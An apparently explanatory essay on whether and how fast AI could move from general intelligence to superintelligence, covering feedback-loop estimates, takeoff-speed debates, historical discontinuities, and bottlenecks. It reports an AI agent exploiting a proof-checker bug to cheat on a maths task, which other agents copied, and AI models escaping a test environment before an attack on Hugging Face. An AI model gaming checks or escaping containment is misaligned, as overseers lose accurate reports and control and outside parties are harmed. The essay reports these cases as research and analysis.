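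They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software gains came while researchers had more and more chips for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* corrects for computing power by a larger factor, about three, which puts r below 1. These corrections are all larger than the distance between most of the measured values and the threshold. They are also based on judgement, so someone with slightly different instincts could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

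Eth and Davidson's forecast also depends on how fast progress would be when AI takes over the research. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. The computing power used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do research on AI software, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems. Eth and Davidson guess that so many extra researchers would shorten the doubling time to a month or two, even before any further acceleration.

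At first, the copies might be much less useful than the same number of human experts. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the required thinking time to fall quickly once such systems exist.

Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large an explosion would be in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They combined three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up, the distance to the physical limits, and r, which they allowed to range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from better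 and more numerous chips.

These percentages are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden say, and their model relies on the estimates of r, so it has all the weaknesses of those estimates. But the percentages describe an outcome that people often leave out of this debate. Three years of progress in one year would be abrupt for a company or a parliament, but much slower than Vinge's "day or two".

### How strong is the loop now?

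The growth equation assumed that research effort doubles whenever software doubles. This would be reasonable if AI did all the research, but today it does only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

- how much a given increase in research effort improves the algorithms, which is r;
- how much better algorithms raise the abilities of the AI;
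- how much those abilities add to research effort.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. A high r is therefore not enough if another link is weak.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents came out, or about three fifths of what is needed.

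This is compatible with Eth and Davidson's analysis, because they ask what would happen once AI does all the work, while Cunningham and colleagues study what is happening while it does some of it. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They admit that their calculation is rough. Engineers may misjudge how much faster they work, and writing code twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean making discoveries twice as fast.

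An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50, and AI learns to improve only one of them. By driving the cost of that process almost to zero, AI can cut the total from $100 to just over $50, but it can't go below $50 unless it learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others. During a growth spurt, it would be hard to tell whether the acceleration would last.

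The feedback loop needs only the narrow ability to find better algorithms. This work is relatively easy to check, since one can run a new algorithm and see whether it is faster, and AI tends to improve quickly at tasks like this. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms while making much slower progress at running a hospital, where good data are scarce and mistakes take years to show up. This would be an explosion in one field. Superintelligence would require the gains to spread to other fields, which the growth equation does not guarantee.

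### Software, chip technology and chip production

The discussion so far has assumed that the chips stay the same. An explosion is hardest to achieve in that case, but it would also be fastest. AI could also help design better chips and produce more of them. That makes three feedback loops, which run at very different speeds.

The software loop is the quickest because its results are only files, so nothing has to be manufactured. A better way of prompting a model or connecting it to tools can be in use within hours. A change that requires a new model takes longer because training the most powerful systems can take months. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten this time.

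In the chip technology loop, AI designs chips that do more computation for the same money, and these chips then run more AI. The returns have been very high. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics processors that run AI, although he and Eth think these estimates may be somewhat too high. By this measure, this loop is stronger than the software loop. But however quickly AI designs a new chip, manufacturing and installing it takes many months.

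The chip production loop is the slowest. Better AI earns money, the money pays for more chip factories, data centres and power stations, and these make it possible to run more AI. Building a chip factory takes years. Capable robots might speed up construction, but only once there are many of them. But this loop doesn't need AI to do any research. Cunningham and colleagues note that a weaker form of it already operates within single companies, which spend the income from one model on chips for the next.

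How long a feedback loop takes is separate from how strong it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this distinction with three quantities: how much a gain in ability helps further research, how quickly progress gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research. If returns are strong, people could see the acceleration coming with a delay of three years, but would have little time to discuss it with a delay of three weeks.

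The loops also reinforce one another. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, each loop has a strength, and progress accelerates when the strengths add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but progress would accelerate if economic loops added 0.4. Epoch AI similarly considers accelerating growth much easier to achieve with software and hardware combined than with software alone.

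If r is below 1 for software, a very sudden escalation is therefore less likely, but an intelligence explosion would still be possible. The acceleration would depend on building new chips and factories, so it would probably take years rather than months.

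## Would general intelligence arrive in one jump or in visible steps?

An intelligence explosion does not require a jump, or discontinuity, meaning a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software doubles infinitely many times within 15 months, yet each doubling follows smoothly from the last. Whether progress is continuous is therefore a separate question from how fast it is, although arguments about "slow" and "fast" takeoff often confuse the two.

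A sudden jump also does not always lead to rapid progress afterward. The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, raised the height record by as much as about 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in technology. The next jump came 42 years later with the Empire State Building and equaled only 19 years of progress.

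### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At today's growth of roughly 3 percent a year, output takes more than twenty years to double.

A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very quick. In a scenario from a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can do any work people do, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows total output under these assumptions, with human output fixed at 100.

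| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1 percent of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the takeoff would count as fast. AI's output grows at a constant rate in both cases, without a jump, so Christiano's test measures the speed of growth but not whether it is continuous.

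The terms "slow" and "fast" are confusing because writers use them differently. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries and "fast" for one of minutes to days. Most of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view of the future.

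Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of world output since prehistory, looking for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling over four times as many years. He found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The records are sparse, but a fast takeoff would probably not be the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks economic output is the wrong thing to test. In a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. Regulation and habit keep new technology out of the economy, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if most of the delay comes from approval. This is a good objection, because output could grow at an ordinary rate while the systems inside a few laboratories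 were changing very fast.

### The debate of 2008

The argument goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length in blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky defended "foom", which he described as a fast and local increase in ability (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). It would take weeks or hours rather than years, and it would leave one AI far more intelligent than anything else around.

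Hanson expected rapid change, although he is usually remembered as the gradualist. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *True Sources of Disagreement*, he guessed that an economy with machine intelligence would have a doubling time of a week to a month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether the change would be "local". He expected companies to trade improved parts of artificial minds, as they do other products, so that one company's advance would soon reach the rest.

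Yudkowsky (2017) recalls in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Hanson also doubted that an AI's overall design mattered very much, and put more weight on knowledge of particular fields and on special-purpose components from many firms. Hanson uses insects as an example in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks their intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, and that researchers could not reproduce all of it even with enough computing power. If general intelligence is like this, no single discovery will complete it.

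Yudkowsky also expected an intelligence explosion to take "less than a week or more than a century". A two-gigahertz processor needs about six days for 10¹⁵ sequential steps and about 160 years for 10¹⁹. The range between those times is narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe, so he thought an explosion was unlikely to fall within it. He called this a fairly naive version of the argument, and it is, because training a large model takes months and building a chip factory takes years, both within the range he considered unlikely.

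### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's better evidence comes from biology. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated only a few million years ago. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains could also work out how to build nuclear power stations and reach the Moon, which chimpanzees cannot do even in part. A modest change in design therefore brought an enormous change in ability. An AI might cross a similar gap between one version and the next.

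Hanson replied that humans made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate culture. On this view, a single human is not so much more intelligent than a chimpanzee, but can learn from everyone who came before. One of the questions in Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, as outlined in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, was how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees each of these two explanations accounts for. The answer matters because language models already learn from the writing of billions of people. If culture explains most of the gap, AI has already made much of that gain and cannot make it again.

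Christiano accepts that the jump from chimpanzees to humans happened but denies that it is much evidence about AI. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, so it is no surprise that they aren't. Developers will work hard to make a chimpanzee-level AI useful, so it would look nothing like a chimpanzee. Things that people deliberately optimise usually improve gradually.

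Yudkowsky answered that what evolution selected for doesn't matter. A fairly small number of genetic changes made humans capable in many fields at once, so he argued that changes of this kind must exist and that AI developers could stumble on one too. He seems right, but one case, under a very different kind of selection, can show that such a jump is possible and still be weak evidence of how likely it is.

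*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* offers another reading, in which our ancestors could make an almost discontinuous jump because they were adding one missing ability. Chimpanzees were already excellent at seeing, moving and dealing with one another, and mainly lacked the ability to handle symbols. On this reading, an AI that had to improve at everything could not make such a jump.

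### A missing insight

The missing piece could also be an idea. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Whoever had such an insight into intelligence might leap ahead of everyone without it. A comment under his later post *Hard Takeoff* quotes him as saying that the jump he most expected would come when an AI understood how to do AI theory.

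Yudkowsky also gave an example of a smooth process with an abrupt result. In December 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi were building the first nuclear reactor out of layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court in Chicago. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons from each splitting atom that split another atom. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rods far enough out, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, and the intensity doubled about 14 times, a sixteen-thousandfold increase.

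One more layer of bricks made a self-sustaining chain reaction possible, just as a small rise in r from below 1 to above it turns fading growth into accelerating growth in the equation for AI research. But the reactor also approached that threshold in visible steps. Each time the physicists pulled the rod out a little further, the counter rose and levelled off, and Fermi knew from his theory what this meant. AI researchers can also measure progress, but they have no comparable theory for interpreting it, and their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

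In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) argues that a decisive insight is unlikely to cause foom, a sudden escalation to superintelligence, because foom would require three rare things together: very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would advance unevenly. If so, the combination is less improbable than it would be if the three were independent, but the objection doesn't make long secrecy any more likely.

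Christiano replies that a worse version nearly always comes first. Before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one that already transforms the world. Yudkowsky agrees that the less intelligent AI will come first, but not that it will transform the world. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80 percent slower. He also asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. In his view, AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano answers that very little money had gone into Go before, so a serious effort could leap ahead. General AI is no longer underfunded in this way, since some of the richest companies in the world are competing to build it.

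### Stored-up chips

A late insight would be more dangerous if a lot of hardware already existed. Suppose the world had enough chips for general intelligence but nobody knew how to program it. People would keep building chips for other uses, and the method could run at an enormous scale on the day someone found it. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked people to imagine an AI suddenly gaining a thousand times as much computing power, and compared this with the fourfold difference in brain volume between humans and chimpanzees.

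Something like this surplus exists today. Eth and Davidson expect the chips used to train a model to run many copies of it afterwards. But this has been true of each recent generation of models, including the weaker ones, so the surplus wouldn't first appear with one decisive system. Developers also use as many chips as they can get, which leaves no large idle stock. A surplus could therefore make a new method spread very quickly, but it would cause a jump only if the method itself were a sudden, large improvement.

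### The record of older technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, studied how often technologies jump. Its researchers looked for promising cases, partly by paying a bounty for suggestions, and found data for 38 trends in 21 areas. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology had been gaining two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

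They counted 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were worth at least a century, and 14 of the 39 were also clear breaks from a well-established trend. Ten events caused those 14. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts 37 trends but also reports ten events.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress in message speed at the earlier rate, and nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. In AI, however, chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks, although the earlier trend for AlexNet covered only two years.

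The technology trends in AI Impacts' collection averaged one clear jump of a century's worth of progress per thousand years. If AI were typical of this collection, the chance of such a jump in the next ten years would be about 1 percent. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately picked cases that looked sudden, and it describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

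Eleven of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped by a century's worth of progress, but none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job did so. This fits Christiano's claim that things improve gradually when people are really trying to improve them, though six trends is a very small sample.

The low rate is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. The study would not have counted a jump of three years' progress, yet three years of progress in AI took chatbots from struggling with school mathematics to solving research problems. The count also depends on which growth curve researchers fit to past data. Royal Navy warships made 17 jumps in two measures of size if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none if one assumes hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. An intelligence explosion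 would follow a hyperbolic curve, so it could look like a series of jumps to anyone extrapolating an exponential one.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

For a while, language models seemed to provide evidence for jumps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked. For instance, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

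In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that much of this came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker accepts only a perfect one. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. If its accuracy per digit improves steadily to 70, 90 and 99 percent, its score rises to 17, 59 and 95 percent, so gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under only two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

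In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, models did no better than chance until their log-perplexity fell below a certain level, then improved. The same happened even on some tests scored on a continuous scale. So some thresholds are real, although Schaeffer's group was right about many of the famous examples.

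All-or-nothing marking is also often appropriate, because partial success can be useless. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that gets past most of a bank's defences has still not broken in. A model can therefore improve smoothly on the measures its developers track and still become useful, or dangerous, rather suddenly. Developers can anticipate this only if they measure partial success before the model can complete the whole task.

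### How general models actually arrived

In 2017, Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's newest Go program, was early evidence for his view over Hanson's. The program learned without any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It did not use the centuries of human knowledge about Go that Hanson's view had treated as a barrier to fast progress. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far stronger than any of them, without an AI improving its own design.

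Language models fit neither Yudkowsky's view nor Hanson's well. Models with one general design now write contracts, software and proofs, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, and there is no large market in separate parts of minds. But these models became general by training on an immense amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters. In a 2021 exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

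Hanson's prediction that no one project would leave the others behind has also held up well. His *Foom Update* (2022) observed that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which is still true on the Intelligence Index. He also argued that the new systems did practically nothing to improve themselves. That argument holds up poorly now that OpenAI rates one of its public models "High" for AI self-improvement.

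Christiano's expectation that weaker versions of general AI would come first has held up best, since general ability arrived in visible steps. GPT-3 could do a little of nearly everything, ChatGPT did it well enough for ordinary people to use, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson. Hanson had expected the first machine minds to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely.

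The economic half of Christiano's prediction is still unsettled. World output would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, and it is growing far more slowly. If much stronger AI systems arrived while growth was still far below that rate, Yudkowsky would have been right that there would be no economic warning.

If there is still a jump to come, it is perhaps most likely to come from fixing models' weak long-term memory. A model that excels at mathematics and programming but can't learn from last month's work resembles the chimpanzee with one missing piece, and better memory might help with almost everything at once. However, developers are already building crude substitutes, such as the software that seems to have helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. These are the worse versions that Christiano expected to come first, and as they improve, a sudden breakthrough in memory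 would add less.

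## What could slow the passage from general intelligence to superintelligence?

An AI doing research still has to wait for chips, training runs and test results, however fast it thinks. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work on a 100-day project 100 times faster, while the other 10 percent takes as long as before. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only 10 times faster, because the slow part would still take 10 days. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

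The work that AI can't yet speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, but the amount of such work may shrink. If AI learned to speed up nine tenths of it as well, the project would finish about 50 times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes, from indirect evidence, that tasks which are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Even a ninefold speed-up would fit ten years of research into about 13 months.

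### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and every test occupies chips. If a company's AI produces a thousand times as many ideas but the company has no more chips, most of the ideas will go untested.

The usual reply is that researchers can work around a scarce input, such as chips, by running smaller tests, stopping unpromising ones early, or thinking longer about which to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input replaces another. The table shows what happens if the amount of thinking grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, assuming each input starts with half the research budget.

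| σ | How well thinking replaces chips | Growth in research output | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | not at all | none | no growth |
| 0.5 | poorly | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | moderately | 10-fold | none |
| 2 | well | 30-fold | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI companies of σ, which measures how well thinking can replace chips. Their two models gave opposite results. In the basic model, thinking replaces chips well. The second model accounts for experiments on the largest AI models needing more chips as those models grow, and there σ is about 0, which means thinking can barely replace chips. They had little data, especially on wages and on the chips that companies use for research.

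The two answers differ over whether small experiments are good enough. If methods that help a small model reliably help a large one, AI can do most of its research with little compute. The supply of chips will limit that research if many methods work only at full size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A σ of exactly 0 is probably too pessimistic, since choosing experiments more carefully must help a little, but any value below 1 still imposes a ceiling.

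Some models of self-improvement leave out shortages of computing power for training or experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes them and examines only when AI thinking can replace human thinking.

### Training time and data

Training a leading model takes months, which limits how many generations developers can produce in a year. A more efficient algorithm helps less than one might expect, because developers have to trade faster training against better models. With an algorithm that is twice as efficient, they can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

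However, some improvements don't need a new model. Developers can repeat the later stages of training on a model they already have. Genewein and colleagues note that these stages, which often use artificial practice tasks, have started to use as much computing power as the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. AI can also improve without any training, by saving proofs, tools and notes for other copies to reuse. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has made people more capable much faster than genetic evolution has.

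Training data may also run short. According to one estimate cited in their preprint, developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but training a model carelessly on its own output tends to make it worse.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, shows a way around this. It looked many moves ahead, learned from what it found, and so searched more effectively the next time. A language model can similarly work on a problem for a long time and then train on the answers that pass a check. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. In fields without such checks, a shortage of data will probably matter more.

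### Factories, electricity and tenfold growth

Chips and power stations take years to build, but Genewein and colleagues expect the useful computing power available to AI to keep growing quickly anyway. They measure "effective" computing power, which counts more efficient software as if it were extra chips. Their estimate multiplies three yearly trends:

- a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation;
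- spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold;
- algorithms become 3 times as efficient.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At tenfold growth per year, the world would have ten billion times as much effective computing power after ten years. *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック* (一色, 2026) retells a thought experiment from the preprint in which the models never improve, but a world that could run only 1,000 AGIs at first could run 100 million five years later.

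The projection assumes that all three trends continue, and growth in spending is the least likely to last. Growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies spending about 9,500 times in a decade. Even if spending started at $100 billion a year, it would exceed $950 trillion a year, roughly eight times what the world economy produces now. Chips can also sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, so buying more of them doesn't always produce proportionally more computation.

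Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate the effect of better chips and algorithms without any growth in spending. These alone would make a fixed task at least four times cheaper every year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing power today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* wrongly derives the $1,000 from the tenfold trend, which would give ten cents. That trend includes growth in spending, and buying more chips does not make any one task cheaper.

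They call the result "cognitive industrialization". Work that only the richest companies can now afford, such as the AI runs behind the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, would become a cheap commodity even if nobody built a better model. Recent price cuts support this. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, partly because of competition between companies. 一色 reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 percent, three weeks after releasing it.

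But cheap copies of today's models are not superintelligence, and each better model may need far more computing power. Genewein and colleagues also expect some of the savings to disappear in contests such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders would both use more AI.

The preprint's projections have also changed. In July, Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026) reported a projected 10,000-fold increase in effective computing power by the end of the decade, while the revised preprint gives 1,000-fold. If computing power grows tenfold a year, the two figures differ by one year of growth.

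### Tests in the physical world

Computers can't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". An AI could propose new laws of physics quickly, but confirming them would take as long as the experiments do.

AI could run fewer experiments by choosing them better, and could replace others with simulations. But nobody can simulate the weather or a living organism precisely for long. This limit largely doesn't apply to research on algorithms, which happens on computers. That is another reason an intelligence explosion might stay confined to software at first.

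Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the preprint, suspects a deeper problem, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would have no calculus and no theory of gravity. If they are right, AI would have to learn new concepts from observation, at the pace of ordinary science.

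The comparison is a little unfair, because no single person in 1600 could have found general relativity either. It took many people several generations. AI's mathematical results of 2026 only partly weaken the argument. They show that AI can prove things nobody had proved before, but a new proof can be built from existing concepts.

### AI that checks its own work

A self-improving system needs a way to test whether a change has made it better. If the test has a fault, a system under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit the fault instead of improving. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example.

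Paglieri and colleagues (2026) set up a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

This is a bad sign for self-improvement, since mathematics is the field where automatic checking should work best. If nobody notices such a fault, each round of training can make a model better at cheating while its real abilities stall or get worse.

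Developers could use AI to write new tests and to watch for cheating. They could also judge a system by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which is much harder to fake. But scientific progress is slow to measure, which would slow any loop that relied on it.

### Google DeepMind's four routes

How much each limit matters depends on how AI gets from general intelligence to superintelligence. The June preprint describes four routes, which its lead author discusses again in a 19 November essay, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026). The table draws on the preprint and a detailed Russian summary of the essay, *Что будет после AGI*.

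| Route | How it would work | Main frictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power for each question | Shortages of data, money and electricity; shrinking gains from size |
| New paradigms | A new design or training method fills gaps such as learning on the job | Nobody can predict a breakthrough, and a new method may bring new bottlenecks |
| Collectives of agents | Many AGIs divide up work like a company or a research field | Coordination costs, errors that spread, manipulation and collusion |
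| Recursive self-improvement | AI improves its code, its training data and its division of labour | Harder research, slow experiments and faulty evaluation |

Genewein and colleagues expect that improving individual models will take new ideas as well as more chips, because brute-force search fails in practice even at chess. Strong chess programs rely on good methods for choosing which moves to examine. Scaling alone would be enough only in theory, where a program with unlimited computing power could search through every possible answer.

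Collectives of AGI agents are the route to superintelligence that depends least on better models. Genewein argues that running AGI faster and in far more copies might by itself lead to some forms of superintelligence. According to *Что будет после AGI*, he cautiously estimates that, even with physical and economic limits, the number of available agents will grow a thousandfold by 2030 and a billionfold within a decade. However, human organisations benefit from members who know different things. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but the preprint leaves open how much they gain from working as a group.

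Research gets harder over time, which could slow AI self-improvement. The preprint cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers after about 15 months. That would address the shortage of researchers, but they would still need chips and time for their experiments.

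The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up another. Genewein concludes that blocking a single route, for instance by limiting the computing power for training, would not necessarily stop progress. According to the preprint, governments might also slow AI down deliberately after an accident or public backlash, but competition between countries could override such decisions.

Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence, though they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. They consider a halt exactly at the human level unlikely, because several frictions would have to be insurmountable at once. This seems right, since there is no reason for a shortage of chips or electricity to begin just as AI reaches the ability of a median person. The abstraction barrier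 is the main exception, because it concerns the limits of human concepts.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long chain of causes between more capable AI and its effects on society. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there is time to shape both. They apply this argument even to AI that improves itself.

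Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to widespread use into stages. Researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, individuals try it out, and people eventually adapt how they live and work. Better test scores show progress only at the first stage. World output is still growing at an ordinary pace despite the AI results of 2026, which fits this view.

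Slow adoption of AI in hospitals and courts does little to delay the loop in which AI improves AI software. When a company's AI finds a better algorithm, only that company has to adopt it. Slow adoption could still delay the loop indirectly, because companies that earn less from AI can buy fewer chips.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the claim that risks arise only at deployment, because it began during an internal test, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment. But the attack also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and, according to 一色, found that the methods were ordinary and only the scale was new. Better defences against ordinary methods would be one such external limit.

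Their argument also covers less than its name suggests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a point-by-point reply, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide work excludes superintelligent AI, which they "view as incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their argument therefore can't show that superintelligence won't arrive. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which company heads could leave most or all big decisions to AI. If that counts as normal, he and the people who expect rapid change disagree less about how capable AI will become than about how quickly the world will change.

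### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what even a small child knows about the physical world. To plan well, he says, a system needs a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that lets it predict the results of its actions.

He has also argued that a model that writes one word at a time will accumulate errors. If each word has a 1 percent chance of ruining the answer, a 100-word answer has a 37 percent chance of avoiding such an error, and a 500-word answer has less than a 1 percent chance.

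The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* reported in 2025 that LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agreed that larger language models alone would not be enough. Hassabis and LeCun both wanted new architectures. According to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, Hassabis still expected AGI in about 2030 when he spoke in 2026, but thought it might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" in areas such as memory and continual learning.

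The main dispute is whether developers can add the missing parts to today's models or have to start again. In a 2025 safety paper, Google DeepMind saw no fundamental blockers that would keep AI at the human level "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)". The phrase "broadly interpreted" makes this claim hard to refute, because almost any addition could count as part of the current paradigm.

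The results of 2026 count most against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. A long proof needs many correct steps, and models now produce such proofs. His calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the whole answer, but a model can notice and correct a mistake. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also some evidence against him, since a model has to work out how each unfamiliar game responds to its actions.

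However, a simple game is much easier to model than a kitchen, and neither games nor proofs test LeCun's point about the physical world. GPT-6 Astra also did much better when software stored its earlier reasoning, which fits his view that the models themselves still lack something.

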